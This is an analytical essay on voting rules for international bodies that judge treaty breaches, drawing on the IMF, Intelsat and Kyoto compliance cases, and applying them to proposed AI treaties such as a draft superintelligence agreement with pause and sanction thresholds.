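In their example, two countries each get a benefit of 1 from acting, but only if both act. A country's cost is either 0.5, in which case it wants to act, or 1.2, in which case it does not. If only one wants to act and both do, the willing country gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.2, for a joint gain of 0.3. Both would therefore gain in the long run from a rule that let either commit the other.

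Now suppose that the choice comes up again and again, and that each country is equally likely to have the high or the low cost each time. Such a rule is worth an average of 0.2 per round to each country, while unanimity is worth only 0.125. But the reluctant country can save 0.2 at once by refusing to take part. In the model, refusal ends all future cooperation. The country therefore complies only if

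cost − benefit ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × average gain per round,

where δ is the value it puts on the next round relative to this one. Here both the saving and the average gain are 0.2, so it complies if the next round is worth at least half as much to it as the present one. If δ is lower, the rule collapses. Unanimity survives because it never asks anyone to act against its own interest.

Maggi and Morelli find that no threshold between the ideal majority and unanimity is worth choosing. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, makes defeats rarer, but a country that does lose is just as tempted to cheat. In their model, majority rule works better than unanimity where governments are stable, decisions are frequent and the stakes are low. Surprisingly, it also works better where members have similar preferences, because cooperation is then worth more and a country that cheats has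 more to lose.

This reasoning applies more to sanctions than to findings. The IAEA Board can declare a breach without the cooperation of the states that voted no, but a trade embargo fails if a large economy ignores it. The model therefore gives some support to the existing arrangement, in which a majority of the Board can make a finding but any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions.

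The assumption that nobody knows which side they will be on is weak in arms control, where some governments expect to accuse and others expect to be accused. Maggi and Morelli accept that such lasting differences would change the result. They guess that if some members have less to lose from a breakdown in cooperation, the best rule may give only those members a veto. They also suggest that expelling a cheat would be a more believable punishment than ending all cooperation, but the Chemical Weapons Convention rules out expulsion.

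### The rules that organisations adopt

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They sorted the rules into unanimity, majority (including two-thirds and similar thresholds) and weighted voting. Majority rules were the most common.

Two of their results fit Maggi and Morelli's model. Organisations concerned with international security were 48 percentage points more likely to choose unanimity, with other factors held constant, as one would expect if states keep vetoes for high stakes. Unanimity was also less likely in organisations with more founding members. Its estimated probability was about 50 per cent with five founding members, 25 per cent with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. Hooghe and Marks (2014), using separate data, also link large memberships to the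 surrender of national vetoes.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory also predicts both patterns. Losing a vote does more harm when the stakes are high, and unanimous agreement is harder to reach when there are many members. The data therefore can't show that the lack of an enforcer is the reason for unanimity. They also don't clearly support the prediction about similar preferences, since large organisations probably have the most varied members yet mostly choose majority rule.

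The data also provide little evidence about findings of noncompliance, because Blake and Payton recorded the rule that each organisation's highest body uses for ordinary business, not the rule its executive organ uses to judge a breach. The IAEA and the OPCW deal with security, where unanimity is common, but both have far more than 40 members, and neither requires unanimity for a finding.

Maggi and Morelli's model also predicts that organisations will move from unanimity to majority rule and never back. Blake and Payton have data only on the rules at founding, and note that organisations very rarely change their voting system. Among new organisations, unanimity became more common over time. Gould (2016) says consensus is also becoming more common in international organisations, and discusses six competing explanations.

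The spread of consensus doesn't necessarily mean that states have been taking back their vetoes. In an earlier paper, Payton argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote", so a consensus can still rest on a majority rule, as it does at the IAEA.

Weighted voting was most common in organisations that depend on a few members. Being a bank or a fund raised an organisation's estimated probability of using weighted voting by 76 percentage points, regulating a single commodity raised it by 30, and having a great power among the founders raised it by only 8.

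## Weighted votes and concurrent majorities

Weighted voting protects the members that an organisation most needs to keep, such as the main lenders to a fund. A concurrent majority protects a group of states, because a decision fails unless most of the group agrees, however many outsiders favour it. Article 15(10) of the League Covenant was an early example. Neither rule is common where states judge one another's breaches, but the Kyoto Protocol on climate change uses a concurrent majority.

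### Votes and power

Suppose states A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a finding needs 51. B has 49 times as many votes as C but is no more useful as an ally, because A can reach 51 with either of them, and B and C together have only 50.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures this kind of power. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a combination if the others would lose without it. Its index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

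| Winning combination | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each, which makes five in all. Their indices are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

A small change in the threshold can change these figures greatly. If a finding needs 52 votes, C can no longer help A to win, so A and B have half the power each and C has none. If it needs all 100, each state can block it, so each has a third of the power.

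Luxembourg was once in C's worst position. In the early European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Adopting a proposal from the European Commission took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the outcome only if the other states cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

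The index treats all combinations as equally likely, but they seldom are. If C always votes with A, the two have 51 votes together and B has no influence.

For findings of noncompliance, the power to block matters most. A alone can block any finding, including one against itself, much as the EU could under the Aarhus Convention. Barring A from voting on its own case would not solve this, because B and C together have only 50 votes and a finding needs 51. If the threshold fell to a majority of those 50 votes, B could find A noncompliant without C's agreement. Proposals to weight votes by AI capability face the same difficulty.

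### The Monetary Fund and Intelsat

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, bases votes mainly on each member's financial contribution. Most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, but a few, such as changing members' contributions or amending the Fund's treaty, need 85 per cent of all votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can veto these decisions alone. Japan, China and Germany could also block them by voting together, since they have more than 15 per cent between them. In 2010 members agreed on reforms that gave China and other emerging economies more votes, but the reforms could not take effect until the US Congress approved them in December 2015.

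The IMF also judges whether members have broken their obligations, and the required majority rises with the penalty. A majority of the votes cast can bar a member from borrowing. Suspending its voting rights takes 70 per cent of all votes, and expelling it takes 85 per cent. The United States alone could therefore block an expulsion, but to block a suspension it would need allies with more than 13.5 per cent of the votes. In February 2013 the IMF's board censured Argentina for publishing inaccurate figures on inflation and growth. It lifted the censure in November 2016, about a year after a new government took office.

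Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, allocated votes by investment. The American company Comsat began with 61 per cent. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped any governor's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent.

A decision on a matter of substance needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. Opponents therefore normally needed at least four governors and more than a third of the votes to block a decision, so even a governor with 40 per cent needed three allies.

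Intelsat left it to its Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote rather than a weighted vote, to decide whether a government had broken the agreement. The drafters evidently thought that investors should control the business but not judge other governments.

### The Kyoto Protocol's double majority

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of industrialised countries only. Its compliance committee has two branches of ten members each. The enforcement branch rules on breaches, and the facilitative branch gives advice and early warnings.

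Governments argued for years about who should sit on the committee. Membership was among the issues still open when talks failed in The Hague in 2000, according to UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat. Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of environmental groups, says some industrialised countries outside the EU wanted an outright majority on the enforcement branch because only industrialised countries would come before it. Developing countries instead won a division of seats by region, which in practice gave them six of the ten seats.

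The voting rule partly made up for this. The draft decision in UNFCCC (2005) requires both branches to seek consensus and, as a last resort, to decide by three-quarters of the members present and voting. The enforcement branch also needs a majority of its members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries. The draft decision requires this double majority only for the enforcement branch, although Climate Action Network describes it as applying to both.

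The double majority adds less protection than it seems to. If all ten members vote, three-quarters means eight, so any three members can block a finding even without it. The double majority also lets any two of the four industrialised-country members block a finding, because a 2–2 split is not a majority. It therefore changes the result only when two industrialised-country members vote no and everyone else votes yes. The requirement for a majority of the six developing-country members changes nothing when all ten vote, since any eight yes votes include at least four of the six.

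The double majority has only a small effect on voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index. Each member would have 10 per cent of the power without it. With it, each member from an industrialised country has 11.1 per cent and each of the others has 9.3 per cent.

UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022) require the committee's members to act independently, whereas IAEA governors vote on instructions from their governments. Members must also take an oath and stay out of any case in which they have a conflict of interest. A case can begin without one government accusing another, because expert teams review each industrialised country's reports and pass unresolved problems to the committee.

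### The enforcement branch's findings

Greece was the first country the enforcement branch found in noncompliance. In 2007 it had moved responsibility for its emissions inventory from a contractor to a ministry, and experts doubted that the new staff could do the work. That year's inventory arrived seven months late. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) shows that the branch adopted a preliminary finding by consensus in March 2008 and confirmed it by 8 votes to 1 on 17 April. Greece had to submit a plan to correct the problem and could not take part in the protocol's emissions trading until it had done so.

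René Lefeber of the Netherlands, one of the four members from industrialised countries, was the only dissenter. If a second member of that group had joined him, the vote would have been 7 to 2. That would still have met the three-quarters rule, but the group would have split 2 to 2 and the finding would have failed.

The table gives the branch's findings from 2008 to 2012.

| State | Final decision | Trading rights restored | Time without them |
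|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | 28 June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 11 months |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |
| Slovakia | 17 August 2012 | Kept them | None |

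The date of Greece's return comes from the Climate Litigation Database. Bulgaria's dates come from the UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2010) and from IISD (2011), a research institute that follows environmental talks. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) covers the last four cases and the end of Croatia's case.

Most of these cases concerned a country's system for measuring its emissions. Croatia's was about how much it was allowed to emit, and it was the only one of the seven countries to lose its trading rights for more than a year. The branch voted 9 to 0 against Croatia, with the Russian member abstaining (UNFCCC, 2009). It had also voted 9 to 1 on which experts to consult (UNFCCC (2009) lists the names). Croatia appealed to the meeting of all parties in January 2010. The meeting can override the branch only by a three-quarters majority,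 so the finding stood while the appeal was pending. Croatia withdrew its appeal in July 2011 (UNFCCC, 2011) and accepted the experts' figure that December.

The UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists twelve enforcement cases. The later ones concerned Monaco, Kazakhstan, Liechtenstein and Ukraine. Ukraine's second case ran from 2016 to 2017 and concerned a missing report on whether it had met its target, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II*.

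At least two of the seven final decisions in the table went to a vote, those on Greece and Croatia. The double majority did not change the result in either case. Attendance was a bigger problem. The branch needs three-quarters of its members, or eight, for a quorum. Four of its six meetings between October 2011 and October 2012 lacked one, and it had to collect the missing votes electronically. The committee blamed late withdrawals and complained that some members could not get their travel paid.

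All the countries that lost their trading rights got them back by correcting the problem or, in Croatia's case, by accepting the experts' figure. Several had a financial reason to do so because they had spare emission allowances to sell. Under Article 18 of the protocol, binding consequences require an amendment, and governments stopped considering one in 2012 without adopting it. The penalty worked without an amendment because a country needs the other parties' cooperation to trade with them.

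### Canada

The enforcement branch examined Canada in 2008 because it had not set up its registry of emission allowances on time. By the hearing in June, Canada had established the registry, and the branch closed the case by consensus. The branch still recorded that Canada had been in noncompliance when the experts published their report. Canada asked for this sentence to be deleted, arguing that the branch could decide only whether a country "is" in breach, not whether it was. That rule would let a government avoid any finding by correcting the problem just before the vote.

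Canada's emissions were a much bigger problem. It had promised to keep them 6 per cent below their 1990 level on average from 2008 to 2012, but official projections put them 21 per cent above that level. Under the compliance rules, a country that missed its target would have to make up the excess, plus another 30 per cent, in the next period. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving the protocol.

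The facilitative branch wrote to Canada in February 2012, using its power to give an early warning for the first time. Canada answered that it would no longer be a party "when compliance would be assessed" and saw "little value" in further talks. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. The branch published the letters and closed the matter.

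No voting rule could have produced a finding in time, because the final emissions figures did not yet exist. The case also shows a limit of collective vetoes, since Canada could not block a finding alone. It would have needed two members from industrialised countries, or any three members, to vote against one. Leaving was a surer way to avoid a finding, because all the members had sworn to be impartial.

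### Fifteen late reports

The facilitative branch's only other case began in May 2006. South Africa, as chair of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, complained that 15 industrialised countries had not submitted reports on their progress. The 15 included Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia.

Some members of the branch objected that a state could not complain on behalf of a group, and that the complaint did not name each country or give evidence against it. After failing to reach consensus, the branch voted on 21 June. The UNFCCC's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the deliberations in the facilitative branch* (2006) gives the results.

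| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the complaint | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Do not proceed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Drop the case against Latvia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Drop the case against Slovenia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Latvia and Slovenia had submitted their reports by then. For the other 13 countries, the branch could not agree either to proceed or to stop, and the complaint lapsed.

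Both of the main proposals received tied votes, so they would have failed under a simple majority as well as under the three-quarters rule. The branch had no default outcome for when a vote failed. If its rules had let a complaint proceed unless three-quarters voted to stop it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, the 13 cases would have gone ahead.

In *Das System der Erfüllungskontrolle des Kyoto-Protokolls*, Oberthür and Lefeber (2012) consider the lack of use of the facilitative branch to be the system's main weakness. Both sat on the enforcement branch, so they may have judged it favorably, but the record supports them. The enforcement branch received its cases from experts and usually reached a decision. The facilitative branch received only one complaint from governments, and its members split evenly on it.

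### Chambers, and who can block

The Global Environment Facility, the fund that helped pay for Russia's phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, combines weighted voting with concurrent majorities. If its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of donors that have given 60 per cent of the money, so recipients and donors can block each other's proposals.

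The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beneath the high seas, divides its 36-member Council into four chambers. The largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters each have a chamber of four states. The developing countries elected to the remaining seats form the fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it.

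However, the Council does not make the final decision on serious breaches. The authority can suspend a state's rights for gross and persistent violations only after a special chamber of judges has found that they occurred.

The next table compares the smallest groups that can block a decision if every member votes. The last row describes a hypothetical treaty with 100 members, in which a decision needs both a majority of all members and a majority within a group of five.

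| Body | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|
| IMF, decisions needing 85 per cent | The United States alone |
| Intelsat board, matters of substance | 4 governors with more than a third of the votes |
| Kyoto enforcement branch | 2 members from industrialised countries, or any 3 |
| Kyoto facilitative branch | Any 3 |
| Seabed Council, matters of substance | 3 in a chamber of four, or any 13 |
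| 100 states, with a majority needed in a group of five | 3 of the five |

In the hypothetical treaty, three states can stop a finding that the other 97 support. If one of the five abstains and abstentions do not count, two can stop it, because a 2–2 tie is not a majority.

An accused state in the group of five needs two allies to block a finding against itself, one more than under consensus minus one. It still needs only two if it is barred from voting, because they can tie the vote among the remaining four. Under the Seabed Authority's wording, a finding fails only when a majority of the group opposes it, so an accused state that cannot vote needs three of the other four to vote no.

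### Whether capable states need a veto to join

Critics object that such rules give a collective veto to the states most able to break the treaty. Even if these states are rivals, they may share an interest in weak enforcement, just as the five recognised nuclear powers all wanted weaker disarmament commitments at the 2026 NPT review conference. If several members of a privileged group are breaking the same rule, none has much reason to allow a finding against another.

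The usual reply is that capable states will not join without such protection, and that a treaty without those states is worth little. The seabed rules are the best evidence. Most industrialised countries stayed out of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention because of its mining provisions. A 1994 agreement rewrote those provisions and strengthened the chambers, and Germany, Japan, Britain and others then joined. But the agreement also removed production limits and duties to share technology, so the voting rule may have mattered little. The United States has still not joined, although the agreement guarantees it a seat on the Council.

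Kyoto supports the reply even less. The United States rejected the protocol in March 2001, before governments had settled the compliance rules, and Canada left despite those rules. Powerful states joined the IAEA and the OPCW without a veto over findings, which also counts against the reply.

The Kyoto record shows that members from a privileged group may vote against a country in that group. The finding against Greece needed a majority of the members from industrialised countries, and three of the four supported it. But those members were not acting for their governments, the breach was technical, and Greece was not a great power. The enforcement branch never had to rule on whether a large industrialised country had missed its emissions target by a wide margin, because the country most likely to face such a case had withdrawn from the protocol.

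## Voting rules for findings against states with advanced AI

Unlike Kyoto's enforcement branch, the members of an AI treaty would probably have to judge a great power, because the United States and China lead in AI and could gain the most by secretly exceeding a limit. No such treaty exists as of the end of 2026, and no AI agreement in force seems to let a body of states find a member in breach. EU law comes closest, since the European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to apply the EU's AI Act, but EU law does not bind the American or Chinese government.

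### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, neither of which limits what a country may build. The two texts are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

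Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Either government could complain through the incident channel if it suspected the other of breaking the promise, but no third party would rule on the complaint.

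A stricter agreement does not look close. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Seven more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states,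 gives the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, none of which requires members to judge one another.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is legally binding but not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the council's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, as of October 2026. The United States has signed the convention and China has not. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are for advice and discussion, and the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limits them to non-military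 AI.

### A council of two

Researchers have gone further than governments, but have written more about detecting breaches than about ruling on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, warns that some states may see an advantage in cheating, but does not address enforcement and assumes strong political will.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that sets out a full decision procedure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs in training, and would require permission for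 runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. The Council's "proactive" decisions would require consensus, and each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Under Article XI of the draft, any party can raise a concern about a suspected breach, and the accused party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Council decides whether there was a violation. It can then require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

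The draft does not bar an accused Council member from voting, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A lawyer might object that a verdict on past conduct is not a "proactive" decision, a term the draft does not define. But the draft has no other rule by which the Council could reach a verdict.

| Step | Who decides | Can the US or China block it when accused? | Can another accused party? |
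|---|---|---|---|
| Request an explanation | Any party | No | No |
| Inspect a suspected site | Council, by consensus | Yes | No |
| Pause a monitored training run | Technical body | Yes, by veto | No |
| Find a breach | Council, by consensus | Yes | No |
| Take "Protective Actions" | Any party | No | No |

An accused great power can therefore block every step except the mildest and the most violent. Article XII allows a single state to take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The state needs "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to, but it doesn't need a finding by the Council. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be aiming for superintelligence, which makes that evidence easier to supply.

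Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, and sanctions and similar measures should come first except in emergencies. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but if the United States bombed a data centre, it could block a finding that the attack was disproportionate, just as China could have blocked a finding that the data centre was illegal.

Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling before using force. When the accused is the United States or China, the other parties have little reason to wait, because either country can block a ruling against itself.

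The draft also replaces the voting rules of its own precedents with a veto. It compares its Council to the IAEA Board, which decides by simple majority, and models its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead by default.

A reasonable defence of the draft's voting rules is that they match voting power to real power. Neither government would trust a verdict by others on whether its rival was building superintelligence. The draft therefore lets each run its own verification effort and gives both everything the technical body learns. In this respect the Council resembles the American–Soviet arms treaties more than the IAEA. Under those treaties each side judged the other's compliance for itself, and the usual sanction for a violation was to withdraw. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and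 no international body ruled on the charge.

Barring the accused state from voting would not work on a two-member council, because its rival would be the only judge. Adding members would make recusal workable, but under consensus each new member would also have a veto. The Council also appoints the Director-General and adopts the budget by consensus, so either power could weaken the technical body before it had accused anyone, much as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments.

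### Permission instead of a verdict

The draft is much stricter about training runs that a government declares. A run between the two thresholds needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country's inspectors can block it without proving a breach or winning a vote. An undeclared run above 10²² FLOP is a breach whatever its purpose, so there are fewer facts to dispute.

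Either government could abuse this power to hold up the other's harmless work. It also does not help with hidden sites. China could refuse to approve an American run it knew about, but it could not inspect a suspected secret site without American consent.

Certification works in a similar way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a proposal by Robert Trager and others for certifying whole jurisdictions. If a country needed a current certificate to import AI chips, and members had to vote to renew it, a deadlock would leave the country without one, so the accused country would need the votes rather than its accuser. Losing chip imports would be a serious threat to most countries, but less of one to the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or to China, which is building its own chip industry.

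### How AI cases would differ

Proposed AI treaties often build on nuclear and chemical ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those treaties' councils have usually judged states that most members did not depend on economically, such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. A state accused under an AI treaty may supply the chips, cloud services or models that other members' economies use. Many governments would then have an economic reason to abstain, regardless of the evidence.

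The evidence would also be harder to share. Sarin and uranium leave physical traces that laboratories can analyse, sometimes years later. A training run leaves records that its owner controls, and signs such as heavy power use that have innocent explanations. Scher and colleagues expect much of the information to come from national intelligence agencies, which commonly forbid recipients to pass it on. On a larger council, most delegates might have to choose between believing American intelligence and believing Chinese intelligence when one of those governments is accusing the other, in which case their votes would be far from independent.

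Even when a breach is proven, it may be unclear who is responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the questions of whether the cloud provider or the customer who rented its computers is to blame, and whether a company acted with its government's support. If an American company trained an illegal model in a data centre in a small state, the council might find it much easier to condemn the host state than the United States. The choice of whom to accuse could therefore matter as much as the voting rule.

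The biggest difference is time. By the draft's estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 of them would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ in about 17 hours. Even at half that speed, a run that began when the accuser complained would end before the accused had to acknowledge the complaint. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 16,000 would cost about $500 million, which several governments and many companies could afford.

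This does not mean that a disaster could follow within a day. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous, and larger training runs take longer. A hidden cluster of 16,000 chips might also attract attention before anyone used it. But the OPCW took more than three years to condemn Syria for the attacks of March 2017. A finished model is also easy to copy, so a late verdict might not undo the breach, even if it led to punishment.

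The United States and China could ignore a finding against them. Both can veto UN sanctions, and both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as evidence that states have used force to stop dangerous programmes. The targets in all three cases were much weaker than the attackers, so the examples give little guidance on what would happen if one nuclear power tried to destroy another's data centres.

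### Three accusations before one council

Suppose an AI treaty has a council of 15 states. Five of them, including the United States and China, have advanced AI or an essential part of the chip industry. The evidence of noncompliance is good but incomplete, and every accused state has a seat and votes against the finding.

- One of the two powers stands accused and has no allies. The council votes 9 to 1, with 5 abstentions. Among the five capable states, the count is 3 to 1 with 1 abstention.
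- The accused power has two allies, one of them among the five. The council votes 8 to 3, with 4 abstentions, and the five capable states split 2 to 2 with 1 abstention.
- A small state without advanced AI of its own has let a company train an illegal model on its territory. The council votes 13 to 1, with 1 abstention, and all five capable states vote yes.

These numbers are invented, but they reflect that more governments will probably abstain when the accused state is a power. Abstaining does not count as objecting to a consensus. A concurrent majority requires more yes than no votes both in the whole council and among the five powers. Reverse consensus applies to a finding that a panel of independent experts has already written.

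| Rule | Power alone (9–1–5) | Power with two allies (8–3–4) | Small state (13–1–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Consensus minus one | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails by 1 | Fails by 2 | Passes |
| Concurrent majority | Passes | Fails: 2–2 among the five | Passes |
| Reverse consensus | Stands | Stands | Stands |

A simple majority of the votes cast would produce a finding in all three cases. Under the MIRI draft, the two-member Council could make a finding only against the small state, and only if the United States and China agreed.

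Consensus seems most likely to keep both powers in the treaty, because neither could be found in violation without its agreement. Keeping them in matters more here than in most treaties, since a power that left could openly train whatever it liked, and its rival would probably leave too. Consensus would also do little harm as long as the powers policed each other by other means. It would do the most harm if a power blocked every finding while it completed a dangerous training run, and its rival concluded that only sabotage or an attack could stop it. The small state could use its veto in the same way, and it doesn't need a veto for the great powers to stay in the treaty.

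Under consensus minus one, the small state could not block a finding against itself, and an accused power would need at least one other government willing to defend it in public. But the power could offer a wavering member cheap chips or access to its best models in return for an objection. A power could also protect a client state by objecting itself. If one did so in the third case, the small state would escape a finding that 12 of the 15 members supported.

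If a finding needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, no single ally of the accused can block it. A finding that gets the required ten votes has support well beyond the accuser's allies. But in the first case the five abstentions block the finding, and those members may have abstained only because they depend on the accused power's technology. A council using this rule could regularly condemn small states but never great powers. It might then lose the support of small states, whose help it needs to find chips that companies have moved abroad.

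The opposite failure is also possible. Ten states that could not examine the evidence might find a state with advanced AI noncompliant based on a rival's claims, and that state might leave the treaty over a mistaken finding.

A concurrent majority gives more weight to the states that can best check such evidence and can enforce a verdict by withholding chips. In the first case, the finding passes with the support of three of the other four capable states, so the accused could not easily dismiss it as the envy of countries without AI. In the second case, one ally among the five is enough to cause a tie. If both allies had been outside the group, only the accused would have voted no within it, and the finding would have passed.

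The worst outcome under this rule is that three of the five collude to hide their own training runs. Drafters would also have to decide which states belong to the group, and AI capability can change faster than a treaty can be amended. They could base membership on declared computing power, since the MIRI draft already requires each party to update a register of its chip clusters every 90 days. But a state that hid its chips would understate its capability.

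Reverse consensus is the only rule in the table under which a power with two allies loses. It is also the fastest, because nobody has to assemble a majority while a training run continues. However, a finding could rest on misread electricity data or forged intelligence and still stand. An innocent power would probably ignore such a finding, and other states might cite that precedent to ignore a later finding that was correct. Both powers would also fight over which experts were appointed.

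### A low threshold to pause and a high one to punish

Each of these rules applies to a single vote in which the council decides everything. Several of their failures become less serious if members can stop a suspicious run before they agree on whether it was a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps that a verifier could take as a case becomes more serious. It could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive monitoring, demand a temporary pause of a computing cluster, or impose a partial penalty. Each step burdens the accused state more than the one before, so it makes sense to require more agreement at each step.

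The reasoning can be put in a simple formula. Let H be the harm of failing to act against a guilty state, and C the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if the probability of a breach is greater than

C / (C + H).

Suppose that allowing a dangerous run to continue does 99 units of harm, a mistaken 30-day pause does 1, and mistaken sanctions do 33. A pause is then justified if the probability of a breach is above 1 per cent, and sanctions if it is above 25 per cent. Once a pause has stopped the run, failing to sanction a real breach does less harm because it only weakens deterrence. If weaker deterrence also does 33 units of harm, sanctions require a probability above 50 per cent. An early pause therefore lets the council require stronger proof before imposing sanctions.

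Nobody knows the real values, and governments would disagree about them. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone will set H so high that even slight suspicion justifies drastic action, which is roughly the reasoning behind Article XII. A government that considers this danger remote will mostly see the cost of interrupting its industry. Governments may therefore have to agree about the risk before they can agree on a voting rule.

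The next table gives one possible set of thresholds for the council of 15 and applies them to the same three accusations. It assumes that members who voted yes on the finding would also support the milder steps.

| Step | Agreement needed | Power alone | Power with two allies | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Any one member | Happens | Happens | Happens |
| Inspect | None; 12 votes can stop it | Happens | Happens | Happens |
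| Pause for 30 days | Order by experts; 10 votes can lift it | Happens | Happens | Happens |
| Extend the pause | More yes than no votes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Find a breach | 10 of 15 | Fails by 1 | Fails by 2 | Passes |
| Impose penalties | 10 of 15, and a majority of votes among the five | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Neither accusation against a power leads to a finding, but in both cases the run would have to stop while members argued. In the first case, sponsors would also have at least a month to persuade one abstainer, and an inspection report to show all five.

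Parts of this system already exist in proposals and treaties. Some writers would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development that they judged too risky. The International Monetary Fund requires larger majorities for heavier penalties. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General can change the training limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. It is unclear whether a Council member could veto the change before then. The same draft lets the technical body pause a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but the accused power can veto the pause. Suspending that veto for 30 days would change the treaty substantially without exposing either power to a finding against it.

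A pause only works if the accused government obeys it, and that government controls the data centres on its territory and could keep them running. Disobedience would still help the accusers, because it is much easier to establish whether a government switched off a named cluster than what it was training there. A treaty could make defying a pause a separate breach, much as the IAEA Board treated Iran's failure to cooperate, and require fewer votes to find that a state had committed it.

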